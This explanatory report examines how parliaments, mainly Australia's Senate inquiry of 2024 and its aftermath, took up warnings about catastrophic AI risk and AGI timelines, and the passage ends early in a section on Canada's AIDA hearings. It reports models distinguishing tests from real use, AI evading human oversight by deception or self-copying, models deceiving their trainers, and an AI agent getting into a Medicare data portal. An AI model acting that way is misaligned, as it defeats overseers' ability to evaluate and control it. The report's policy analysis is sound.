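# Testimony on catastrophic AI risk and AGI timelines in parliaments outside the United States and United Kingdom, 2023 to 2025

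## What lawmakers were being told, and how to judge whether they listened

Between 2023 and 2025, parliaments in many countries held inquiries into artificial intelligence (AI) or debated laws to govern it. Much of the evidence concerned familiar matters such as jobs, privacy, copyright and biased decisions. But some researchers, company executives and campaigners also claimed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, might arrive within years or a few decades. Legislators in Australia, Canada, the European Union, South Korea, Japan and Brazil had to decide whether and how to respond.

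### The two claims

In this debate, a catastrophe means mass casualties or the breakdown of society. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Witnesses usually described two routes to such an outcome.

The first route is misuse, in which someone uses AI to help build a biological or chemical weapon or to attack computer systems. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) found that recent systems could give some instructions and troubleshooting help for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons, and that one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Real attempts still took substantial extra resources and expertise.

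The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio reported that experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the harm would be so large. A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still judged that current systems could not pose this risk. They added that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

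An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a date, a range or a probability. The argument for a short timeline starts with computing power. Developers had been increasing the computation they used for training about fourfold a year. Bengio calculated that if this continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much as the largest of 2023, and some would use 10,000 times as much by 2030. Experts disagreed about whether more computation would lead to human-level ability. Some expected it to fix the remaining weaknesses, such as unreliability on long tasks, while others doubted it. Shortages of data, chips, capital or electricity could also stop computation from growing at that rate. But forecasters had also underestimated progress. In a note added just before publication, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had made a breakthrough on a reasoning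 test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

Claims about catastrophic AI risk are separable from claims about when AGI will arrive. A terrorist could use an AI assistant to cause a catastrophe without AGI, and AGI might arrive without any disaster. The timeline affects how urgently lawmakers need to act. An inquiry, a bill and a phase-in period can together take five years or more, so legislators can wait for better evidence if they expect AGI in thirty years, but not if they expect it in five.

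### How the claims reached the agenda

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, but no government did. Its other demands, which attracted less notice but were closer to legislators' usual work, were new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

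A one-sentence statement followed two months later, on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Meta's leaders did not sign. From then on, a witness could tell a committee that the people building the technology shared the worry. But the statement contained no policy and no timeline, so a lawmaker could agree with it and support almost any bill, or none.

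Governments took up the subject at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries included Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The text mentions neither extinction nor AGI, and a good part of it concerns housing, employment, health, fairness and privacy. A government that signed it could therefore legislate only on biased hiring software without contradicting it.

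At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU reached a more concrete agreement, to support AI safety institutes and link them in a network. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom had launched the first around the time of the Bletchley summit. By the Seoul summit, according to the Atlantic Council, the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit. Under the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the institutes might share information about models, monitor incidents and exchange tests. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU were parties to the statement, but Brazil was not.

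A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers said severe risks could come from AI systems that meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying themselves without permission. These texts did not bind parliaments, but they made it easy for members to ask a minister whether the promised institute existed and who was paying for it.

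The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared on 29 January 2025. The UK had commissioned it as host of the Bletchley summit. Ninety-six experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report recommended no policies, but it described an "evidence dilemma" that lawmakers face. Rules made early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

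These sources were less independent than they may have looked to committee members, who sometimes received the same warning from the same few people in a letter, a report and a hearing. Bengio signed the extinction statement and then chaired the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists Harmony Intelligence, an AI safety company that gave evidence to the Australian Senate, among the Australian contributors.

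### The sceptics' case

Some in the field thought these claims were overblown. When the extinction statement came out, InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* reported warnings against alarmism alongside the endorsements.

Part of the objection is that nobody has observed a loss of control on the scale the warnings describe. Bengio and colleagues concede that, for risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Sceptics conclude that this is speculation and that a legislature should not impose legal duties based on it.

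The rest of the objection is that a committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a day spent on extinction can't be spent on scams, fake intimate images, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Bengio counted all of these among the harms already well established. Some critics add that talk of all-powerful future machines flatters the companies selling AI today.

The usual reply to the first point is the evidence dilemma, which is that proof of an irreversible harm arrives too late to be useful. This is fair, but it doesn't settle how much a legislator should spend on which unproven harm. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered the second point in 2023 by saying that governments must confront immediate and future harms together. They can in principle, but attention does get divided in practice, as it did in the report series itself. The 2025 edition covered bias,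 privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on frontier risks and left broader concerns to other assessments, including a United Nations panel. Parliaments that took up catastrophic risk need to be checked case by case for whether they neglected present harms.

### How evidence enters a parliament

In a typical committee inquiry, the committee publishes terms of reference and invites written submissions from anyone. It then calls some of those who wrote in, along with other witnesses, to oral hearings, and clerks publish a transcript. The committee writes a report with recommendations, and members who disagree may attach their own remarks. In many systems the government must then reply in writing. It can reject every recommendation, and an inquiry does not by itself change the law.

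When a ministry drafts a bill, officials have often consulted companies and academics for months before any member sees the text, which may already contain the most important choices. Parliamentary hearings then affect the law only through amendments. In the European Parliament and some other legislatures, one member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's amendments and negotiates the final wording, so a persuasive meeting with that member can influence the law more than a public hearing, and may leave less of a record.

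An inquiry tends to leave a detailed record but have little effect, while a government bill often has more effect and leaves less of a record. Witnesses may have raised the warnings even if the transcript barely mentions them, and extensive testimony doesn't prove that the warnings influenced lawmakers.

### What a compute threshold measures

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a way to identify them. A common method is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The threshold is based on total operations, not operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The total for a large training run includes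 the operations of thousands of chips over months.

The European Commission (2025) offers developers two ways to estimate the total. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. The other suits many large language models and needs only two facts about the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text, counted each time the model processes them). The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The model uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more operations to work backwards and correct the error.

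Meta disclosed enough about its Llama 3.1 model to check the formula. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That matches the figure Meta published. It is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold for presumed "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, and well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order of October 2023. South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a compute threshold.

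Few developers disclose this much. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, but it had to infer some of the totals from benchmark scores. When the group tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission asks providers for an estimate within 30%.

Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and it rises roughly with ability. They also call it a crude proxy for risk, since some small models are dangerous, some huge ones are not, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They would use the threshold as a first filter to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine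 which safeguards a model needs.

Training compute has become a weaker proxy since those thresholds were drafted. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly came from work after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime counts training compute, and none imposes duties based on computation at the time of use. When a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the European method also leaves out the computation that went into the parent. A threshold in a statute is therefore good evidence that its drafters had powerful models in mind, but weaker evidence that the law covers the most dangerous models today.

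### Five stages of engagement

The same five tests can apply to every parliament, whatever its procedure. They apply to each of the two claims separately, because a committee may take up catastrophic risk without mentioning timelines.

| Stage | Test | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | A witness or submission put a catastrophic risk or an AGI timeline on the parliamentary record | General remarks about the "risks of AI" |
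| Questioned | A legislator asked about the warning, disputed it or took it up in debate | Thanks to the witness and a change of subject |
| Reported | A committee or rapporteur set out the warning in an official text | The submission's title in an appendix |
| Turned into a recommendation or amendment | Someone with standing proposed a specific measure on the most capable models or on catastrophic harm | Rules only for high-risk uses, such as hiring or health care |
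| Acted on | A legal duty is in force, or a public body is at work with a budget | A promise to consider, or a bill that lapsed |

The tests are based on substance rather than wording because the same term can refer to different risks. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models (those usable for many tasks). Bengio and colleagues use it to mean the effects of widespread deployment, such as lost jobs. Counting how often the phrase appears in a debate would mix the two meanings.

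Not every parliament goes through the stages in order. A ministry can write a duty for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before any witness has spoken, which meets the last test but not the first. A committee that stops at the third stage may have done its job properly if it weighed the warning, found the evidence too weak and gave its reasons. Such a committee differs from one that lost interest after the hearing.

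It is harder to show that testimony caused a change in the law. Suppose a parliament hears about loss of control in the spring and passes a clause on powerful models in the autumn. The testimony may have prompted the clause, but lawmakers may also have wanted to match the rules of a large trading partner, make model developers give information to the smaller firms that build on their products, or honour a summit declaration their government had already signed. Timing alone is weak evidence because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had brought general-purpose models to every legislature's attention at once. Better evidence would be a clause added to the draft after the testimony in wording close to the witness's own, or a statement from a rapporteur or minister that the warning was the reason for the clause.

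## Australia's Senate inquiry into adopting AI

In 2024, witnesses asked an Australian Senate committee for a public AI safety institute. The committee did not recommend one, although one of its members did, and by 2026 the government was paying for one. The documents support the claim that the testimony was one of several influences on the government's decision, but not that it led to the institute on its own.

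### A committee on adoption

The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, proposed it, according to SmartCompany. The committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy chair.

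The Australian Senate asked the committee to examine the opportunities and impacts of taking up AI, but did not ask it to look into catastrophes. The terms of reference, which open the report's first chapter, *Introduction and background*, list bias, discrimination and error under risks and harms, and cover threats to democracy and the environment in separate items. But the list of harms was only illustrative, and another item covered what other countries were doing to reduce AI risks, so witnesses could also discuss biological weapons.

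The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between 20 May and 11 September 2024. The Senate extended the committee's deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that it could see how generative AI affected the US election. An interim report in October made five recommendations, all about AI in politics and elections. After the US election, the committee concluded that AI did not appear to have influenced the election much.

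The Senate inquiry spent its extra time on deepfakes and disinformation, and most of the rest on personal data, copyright and work, so catastrophic risk did not displace discussion of present harms.

### What people wrote in

In *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, Hunter Jay told the committee in May 2024 that, if trends continued, AI could kill everyone on earth before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. Jay was a software engineer who had co-founded a company that automates fruit picking. He thought the systems of the time posed no existential risk, and he expected the next generation to be tools too. He worried that a later AI might be better than people at nearly every task and able to copy itself and keep improving without human help. Developers train models by reinforcing the behaviour they want, and Jay feared this would stop working once a model could deceive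 its trainers.

Jay thought such a system could plausibly arrive "this decade". He cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had spoken of AGI in four or five years, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had spoken of perhaps even odds on human-level AI within two or three. Both knew the technology well but also had reasons to talk it up. Jay conceded that researchers' estimates varied. He gave no probability of his own, so a senator reading the letter could not tell whether he thought the danger was one in a thousand or one in three.

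Good Ancestors, a charity that develops policy on large-scale risks, describes its submission in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*. The submission covered misuse and loss of control but concentrated on remedies. The charity wanted an institute that would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research into the safety of frontier models and work with similar bodies abroad. It also wanted Australia to change its biosecurity import rules so that suppliers must screen synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they specify, and screening means checking whether an order matches something dangerous. An attacker who gets good advice from a chatbot still needs the material, so this proposal would be worth considering even for a senator who thought AGI was impossible.

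A third submission came from the campaign Australians for AI Safety, on behalf of more than 40 Australian AI experts. It also called for an institute, and it described systems that "might approach or surpass human-level capabilities" but gave no date. The campaign's spokesperson, Greg Sadler, was also the chief executive of Good Ancestors, which had made its own submission. The committee then heard from him in person.

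### The hearing of 16 August 2024

Sadler appeared in Canberra on 16 August with Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) quotes both men. Pour warned that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety", and that the results could be catastrophic if the government did not work to remove those risks. His company's list of large-scale dangers included cyberattacks, bioterrorism, election manipulation and loss of control. Sadler argued that the government would miss its economic goals for AI unless it could convince Australians that it was working to make AI safe.

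Neither man predicted in these statements when AGI would arrive. "Next generation" implies a few years at most, but it refers to the next set of models, whatever their abilities. Leaving out AGI timelines was probably sensible before a committee on adoption, since senators could then support an institute without taking a view on AGI.

Pour also suggested that an institute would help create a "powerful new export industry" in testing AI. It would also have created work for companies like his, which senators had reason to consider, though it doesn't make him wrong about the risk. Microsoft supported the idea at the same hearing. Lee Hickin, its technology and policy lead for Asia, told the committee that Australia needed to join the network of institutes that other countries were forming. Because the institute might one day test Microsoft's AI, the company's support made the idea look less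 like a campaigners' project, though a more suspicious senator could have taken it as a sign that the institute would be less of a threat to the industry.

Senator Pocock took it up. He was concerned that the industry minister, Ed Husic, had created temporary expert groups but no lasting institute, although Australia had agreed at Seoul to support such bodies. When he heard what Canada and the United Kingdom spent on theirs, he replied, "That seems very doable to me".

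That line reaches us through the campaign's press release, which naturally picked the moments that helped its case. The committee's own records back up the general picture. When witnesses cannot fully answer a senator in the room, they take the question "on notice" and reply in writing. The Australian Senate's *Additional Documents* page lists five such replies from Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence:

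| Senator | Subject of the follow-up |
|---|---|
| Pocock | Funding and structure of an AI safety institute |
| Pocock | Regulating deepfakes |
| Shoebridge | Engaging government on safety issues that cut across departments |
| Shoebridge | How the Canadian and EU AI acts would apply in Australia |
| Sheldon | Workplace participation |

Senators wanted to know what an institute would cost and how to organise it. They also treated two specialists in catastrophic risk as general experts on AI, asking them about deepfakes and the workplace. The five subjects listed don't include weapons, loss of control or the arrival of AGI, but the list leaves out questions the witnesses answered on the spot, so senators may still have asked about them. The warning about catastrophic risk did pass the second test, at least in that senators took an interest in its proposed remedy. There is no comparable sign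 of interest in the AGI timeline.

Senators gave much of their attention to Google, Amazon and Meta, which also appeared on 16 August. The same page lists 59 sets of written answers, 14 of them from these three companies. Senators pressed the companies on whether they trained their models on people's emails, photographs and household voice recordings. The senators' frustration with the replies influenced the final report more than the warnings about catastrophe did.

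### The case that Australia worried too much

A month earlier, on 16 July, the committee had heard nearly the opposite advice from Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the University of Adelaide's machine learning institute. The University of Adelaide's *‘AI is the technology of our time’* (2024) quotes him blaming a national "focus on risk instead of opportunity" for Australia's slowness to adopt and benefit from AI. He told senators that Canada and South Korea had spent billions, and that Singapore had just spent another billion. He wanted Australia to build its own large language model, trained on Australian data, partly to keep the skills in the country.

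Shoebridge asked van den Hengel about public fear, saying that governments had promised to retrain workers in manufacturing and garment-making but had not done so. Van den Hengel answered that those industries had left for countries with better productivity, and that AI was Australia's chance to improve its own.

His evidence was about the downsides of caution and did not settle whether a future model could help someone make a weapon. Some of it was also weaker than it sounded. He cited Australia's rank of 93rd out of 133 countries for economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's products are. But Australia ranks low largely because it exports so much ore, coal and gas, so the ranking is weak evidence that worrying about AI slowed its adoption.

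The government, by contrast, attributed low adoption partly to low public trust in AI, in a 2023 discussion paper that the committee quoted. If so, visible safety work should speed up adoption, as Sadler also argued. Both effects could be real, since companies may hesitate for fear of new rules and their customers may hesitate because no rules exist. The Australian Government (2026) later reported that 40% of small and medium businesses had adopted AI. They did so without a dedicated AI law, which suggests that adoption did not require one, but the figure doesn't show whether a law would have helped or hurt.

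Despite their differences, van den Hengel and Pour both asked for public money to give Australia influence over a technology that other countries were building. Van den Hengel told senators that Australia's opinion of AI was "almost entirely irrelevant" because the country was not an active player. Pour wanted an institute partly to make Australia relevant.

### What the committee wrote about catastrophe

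The first chapter of the committee's final report describes AGI as a field of research that tries to create systems with human-like intelligence and the ability to teach themselves. It adds that popular culture would recognise such systems from films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. For a more formal definition, it cites a web page by Amazon's cloud business, which calls AGI a "theoretical representation" of a complete AI. Jay had given the committee a date and named the executives who held similar views, but the definition treats the subject as science fiction. It gives no forecast and does not mention that the leading companies were trying to build AGI. The chapter on regulation does not use the term.

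The Australian Senate inquiry's report treats catastrophic risk seriously but briefly. Its second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, covers bias, transparency, privacy and misuse such as deepfakes before giving four paragraphs (2.36 to 2.39) to "Frontier AI models and catastrophic risks of AI". The first defines frontier models as general-purpose systems with abilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security, such as designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control. The other three draw on the Good Ancestors submission to describe the Bletchley Declaration and what Australia agreed to by signing it.

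A footnote credits the definition to the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter. It is an odd definition to legislate from, because a model counts as "frontier" if it could cause these harms, so the committee never had to say whether any existing model qualified or how likely a future one was to qualify. The four paragraphs include no estimate of probability, cite no sceptic, and quote no one from the hearing of 16 August. They mention that governments had called the harm potentially catastrophic, but not that experts disagreed about it.

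(The phrase "existential risks" does occur in the chapter, in a quotation from the Law Council of Australia. The council was using it for concerns about what it means to be human, which have nothing to do with extinction.)

In its own opinion at paragraph 2.157, the committee noted that frontier models may pose severe threats, "such as the ability to design chemical weapons", and concluded that preventing the use of AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes" was a key consideration for regulation. This is enough to pass the third test. But the conclusion is about people misusing AI. The committee's opinion does not mention loss of control, although the list in 2.36 included evading human control and the Bletchley passage mentions "issues of control".

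The committee gave the proposed safety institute even less attention. The idea gets half a sentence at 2.152, in a discussion of auditing, where the committee recorded that several participants wanted a body to oversee AI, "such as an AI safety institute". The footnotes to that sentence cite Sadler's oral evidence and six submissions. Some of these came from people who work on catastrophic risk, including the Existential Risk Observatory, but another came from Infosys, a large technology services company. The committee's concluding remarks do not mention the idea. Its survey of other countries' AI policies covers the United Kingdom and the United States but omits their safety institutes, and its summary of the EU's AI Act omits the duties for general-purpose models.

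### Why general-purpose models became "high-risk"

One recommendation could still have brought frontier models under the law, given what the government was proposing at the time.

In September 2024, about three weeks after Sadler and Pour appeared, the government published a proposals paper on "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. It set out ten duties for developers and for organisations that use AI. These included testing a system before and after release, being open about how the developer made it, and making someone accountable for managing its risks. The paper gave three ways to impose the duties: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law and amend other laws to fit it, or pass a new AI Act for the whole economy.

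A law of this kind classes a system as high-risk according to where people use it. A program that sorts job applications, for example, is high-risk because it affects who gets work. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use in many settings. If such a model helps a customer at home to design a toxin, there may be no employer, hospital or bank for the law to regulate. The simplest fix is to class the model itself as high-risk, so that the duties fall on its developer however customers use it. The government's paper asked for views on how its principles might apply to general-purpose models.

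The committee's first recommendation was a new AI Act for the whole economy. Its second was to define high-risk uses by principles, with a list of examples, and its third was to explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list.

The committee gave its reasons in paragraphs 2.175 to 2.177. It complained that the developers were opaque, had enormous market power and resisted accountability. It accused them of the "overt and explicit theft" of copyrighted work and of taking personal information without consent, and it objected to their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. It did not list catastrophe among its reasons, and it came closest to discussing safety when it mentioned the breadth and scale of what the models might do.

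The earlier part of the chapter explains the anger. Senators gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which ones had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained its models on publicly available data and referred the senators to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but would not say whether it had used private messages. When asked whether someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to this use, a Meta director said she could not speak to what people did or did not know.

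The committee's third recommendation is arguably a specific measure on general-purpose models, but it is a poor example of a warning about catastrophe turning into a proposal. Developers would have had to test their models whether the senators were worried about chemical weapons or copyright, but the motive affects how such a duty is designed. A committee worried about catastrophe would have needed to separate the few most powerful models from the rest, perhaps with a compute threshold, and to specify tests for dangerous abilities. The recommendation covered small language models with modest abilities as well as the largest, and the tests the committee had in mind were as likely to concern training data as dangerous abilities.

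### The institute and the dissent

McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*, reprint all 13 of the committee's recommendations to answer them. None of the 13 is for an institute. The first three concern regulation, and the fourth is for more support for Australia's own AI capability. Of the rest, three concern work, three concern copyright and creative workers, two concern automated decisions, and the last concerns data centres and other infrastructure.

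Senator David Pocock supported all of the committee's recommendations and thought some should go "further, faster". *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) made four more, the third of which was that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. Pocock wrote that the committee had heard strong evidence for such a centre, and he quoted Sadler, who had told the hearing that Australia's existing National AI Centre was there to promote adoption, which competed with safety. Sadler wanted a separate body on the British model to think about "frontier safety risks with next generation models".

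This is the strongest link between the testimony and a proposal in the Australian case. A witness asked for something, a senator questioned him about the price, and three months later the same senator recommended it, quoting him as the reason. It passes the fourth test for catastrophic risk. But the recommendation came from one independent senator, and the governing party's members had not signed it. The Greens also attached comments, and when the government eventually responded to them, it grouped none of their recommendations under AI safety.

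James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the opposition Coalition, who wrote the dissent, called AI an "unprecedented threat" to cybersecurity and privacy and described the government's inaction as a disgrace. Their national security concerns were foreign states and criminals using personal data to target Australians, along with scams and phishing. They did not list chemical weapons or loss of control among the threats.

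They wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing law could not fill, because they thought it would hold back productivity. Their objection on general-purpose models was about drafting. They argued that if the principles for defining high-risk AI were good enough, a list of examples would be unnecessary. This is reasonable for most uses, but whether a general principle would cover a model with no particular use depends entirely on the wording.

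| | A new AI Act | General-purpose models | A safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee majority | Yes, for the whole economy | List them as high-risk | No recommendation |
| Pocock | Yes, with guardrails in the next sitting period | Agreed with the majority | Fund one in the next budget |
| Coalition members | Last resort only | A list is unnecessary | No recommendation |

The press showed more interest in the passage on frontier AI than the senators had. AdNews, a trade magazine for advertisers, headlined its story *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* and quoted the line about chemical weapons and evading human control. The headline could easily have led readers to believe that catastrophic risk was the inquiry's main finding.

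### From guardrails to a safety institute

The government took sixteen months to reply to the final report. During that time it moved away from the law the committee had asked for and towards the institute, which the committee had not asked for.

In January 2024, before the committee existed, the government had already acknowledged that existing law did not deal adequately with frontier models, and had promised to support international action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". Its September 2024 guardrails paper gave catastrophic harm, such as through weaponisation, as one reason to regulate AI in advance. The committee's report quotes both statements. The guardrails paper followed the August hearing, but it came out of a process that had started more than a year earlier.

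The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and released its National AI Plan on 2 December. Its formal response to the inquiry, tabled on 1 April 2026, addressed the recommendations by theme and did not mark each one as accepted or rejected. In a passage covering the first three recommendations and Pocock's calls for guardrails and a safety centre, the government wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, which in practice turned down the whole-of-economy AI Act. It did not separately answer whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk, and without an AI Act there was no high-risk list to add them to.

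The institute, the main new measure, has A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Its work includes monitoring and testing frontier models, sharing its findings with ministers and regulators, and taking part in the international network of similar bodies. It is not a regulator, and the response gives it no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

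These jobs are close to the ones Good Ancestors proposed in 2024, but the government may not have taken them from the charity. Sadler had himself asked for the British model, and the network that governments agreed to build at Seoul was meant for bodies doing this sort of work, so Australia could have arrived at the same list without reading any submissions. Pocock's recommendation, Microsoft's support and Australia's own promise at Seoul were all reasons to create an institute, and the response credits no particular witness. The testimony may have helped to sustain an existing commitment, but the evidence does not show that there would have been no institute without it.

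Australia now meets the weaker form of the last of the five tests for catastrophic risk. A public body has a budget and a mandate to test frontier models, but the law places no duty on the companies that build them.

### Too little, too slowly?

In the first half of 2026 Pocock asked about money again, questioning the industry minister, Tim Ayres, at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators examine government spending. In *AI on a budget*, written for Australian Associated Press, Dudley-Nicholson put the funding for Australia's institute at A$29.9 million over four years (slightly more than the figure in the official response), with A$3.5 million of it in the first financial year, compared with $120 million a year for the British institute and $50 million over five years for the Canadian one.

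Britain spends about sixteen times as much as Australia in an average year. Canada, which has a larger population than Australia, spends roughly $10 million a year to Australia's $7.5 million. Ayres told the senators that the institute was beginning its work and would get stronger over time. It was still recruiting. Its general manager for AI governance, Kate Conroy, had led AI work for the Royal Australian Air Force. Pocock asked why the government had not announced her appointment.

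Jay also wrote to the government again. He was glad to see an institute, which he had asked for in 2024. But in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he accused ministers of ignoring the two dangers that mattered most, misuse of highly capable models and loss of control. He said loss of control was potentially two to five years away. He added that a response to a report on adopting nuclear power would certainly discuss physical safety.

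Jay was too hard on the government about misuse. Its response gave very little detail for so large a danger, but it did mention that the Department of Home Affairs was coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, and that the department expected AI to amplify existing national security risks and perhaps create new ones. Jay was right about loss of control. The government wrote about testing frontier models and preparing for AI-related incidents, but did not discuss an AI system that evades the people in charge of it.

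The response gives no reason to doubt Jay's estimate of two to five years, though the estimate may be wrong. Its closest thing to a timeline is about jobs. It cites an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency that did not expect the most significant effects on employment for at least a decade. The analysis was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which was three years old by the time the response appeared. Basing a forecast of AI's economic effects on one old model assumes away most of what Jay was warning about.

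### A second inquiry and a proposed regulator

Parliament returned to the subject in August 2026, this time at the Coalition's initiative. In *Joint Statement*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for a new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. They said it would look at national security, productivity, living standards and whether existing laws were adequate. The statement refers to "moral, strategic and economic challenges" but does not mention catastrophic risk or AGI.

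The new committee was soon criticised for being too gentle. After it heard from Jason Kwon, an executive at OpenAI, the AI researcher Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that it was disappointing that members had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared two weeks later, the deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not given the committee any harder questions to ask (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). The exchange was petty, but Walsh had a point, which also applies to the 2024 inquiry. Senators then had questioned the technology companies persistently about data, but pressing a company about dangerous abilities is much harder without technical staff who can say what to ask and whether the answer makes sense. An institute might eventually provide such staff.

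In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies, seven months after the government had stressed that its new institute would not regulate anyone. Companies would have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). If Parliament passes the plan, companies will have binding duties of a kind that neither the committee's majority nor Pocock spelled out in 2024.

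The proposal came after an AI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Sadler and Pour had asked the government to act before something went wrong. It did so with the institute, though slowly and with a small budget, but it proposed the regulator only after the incident.

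## Canada's hearings on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2023 and 2024

Canada's legislators, unlike Australia's, were already considering a bill when they heard the warnings. The Liberal government had introduced Bill C-27, whose third part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members of the House of Commons industry committee could therefore have turned a witness's proposal directly into an amendment. They discussed both the danger and when it might arrive, and some of their questions were good. But the committee never sent the bill back to the House, and the bill died in January 2025.

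### A list of uses

The first two parts of the bill would have created a new consumer privacy law and a tribunal to help enforce it. AIDA would have regulated AI that companies supply across provincial or national borders, a trade under federal jurisdiction. Its main duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems, which the original text left the government to define later by regulation. The text defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual.

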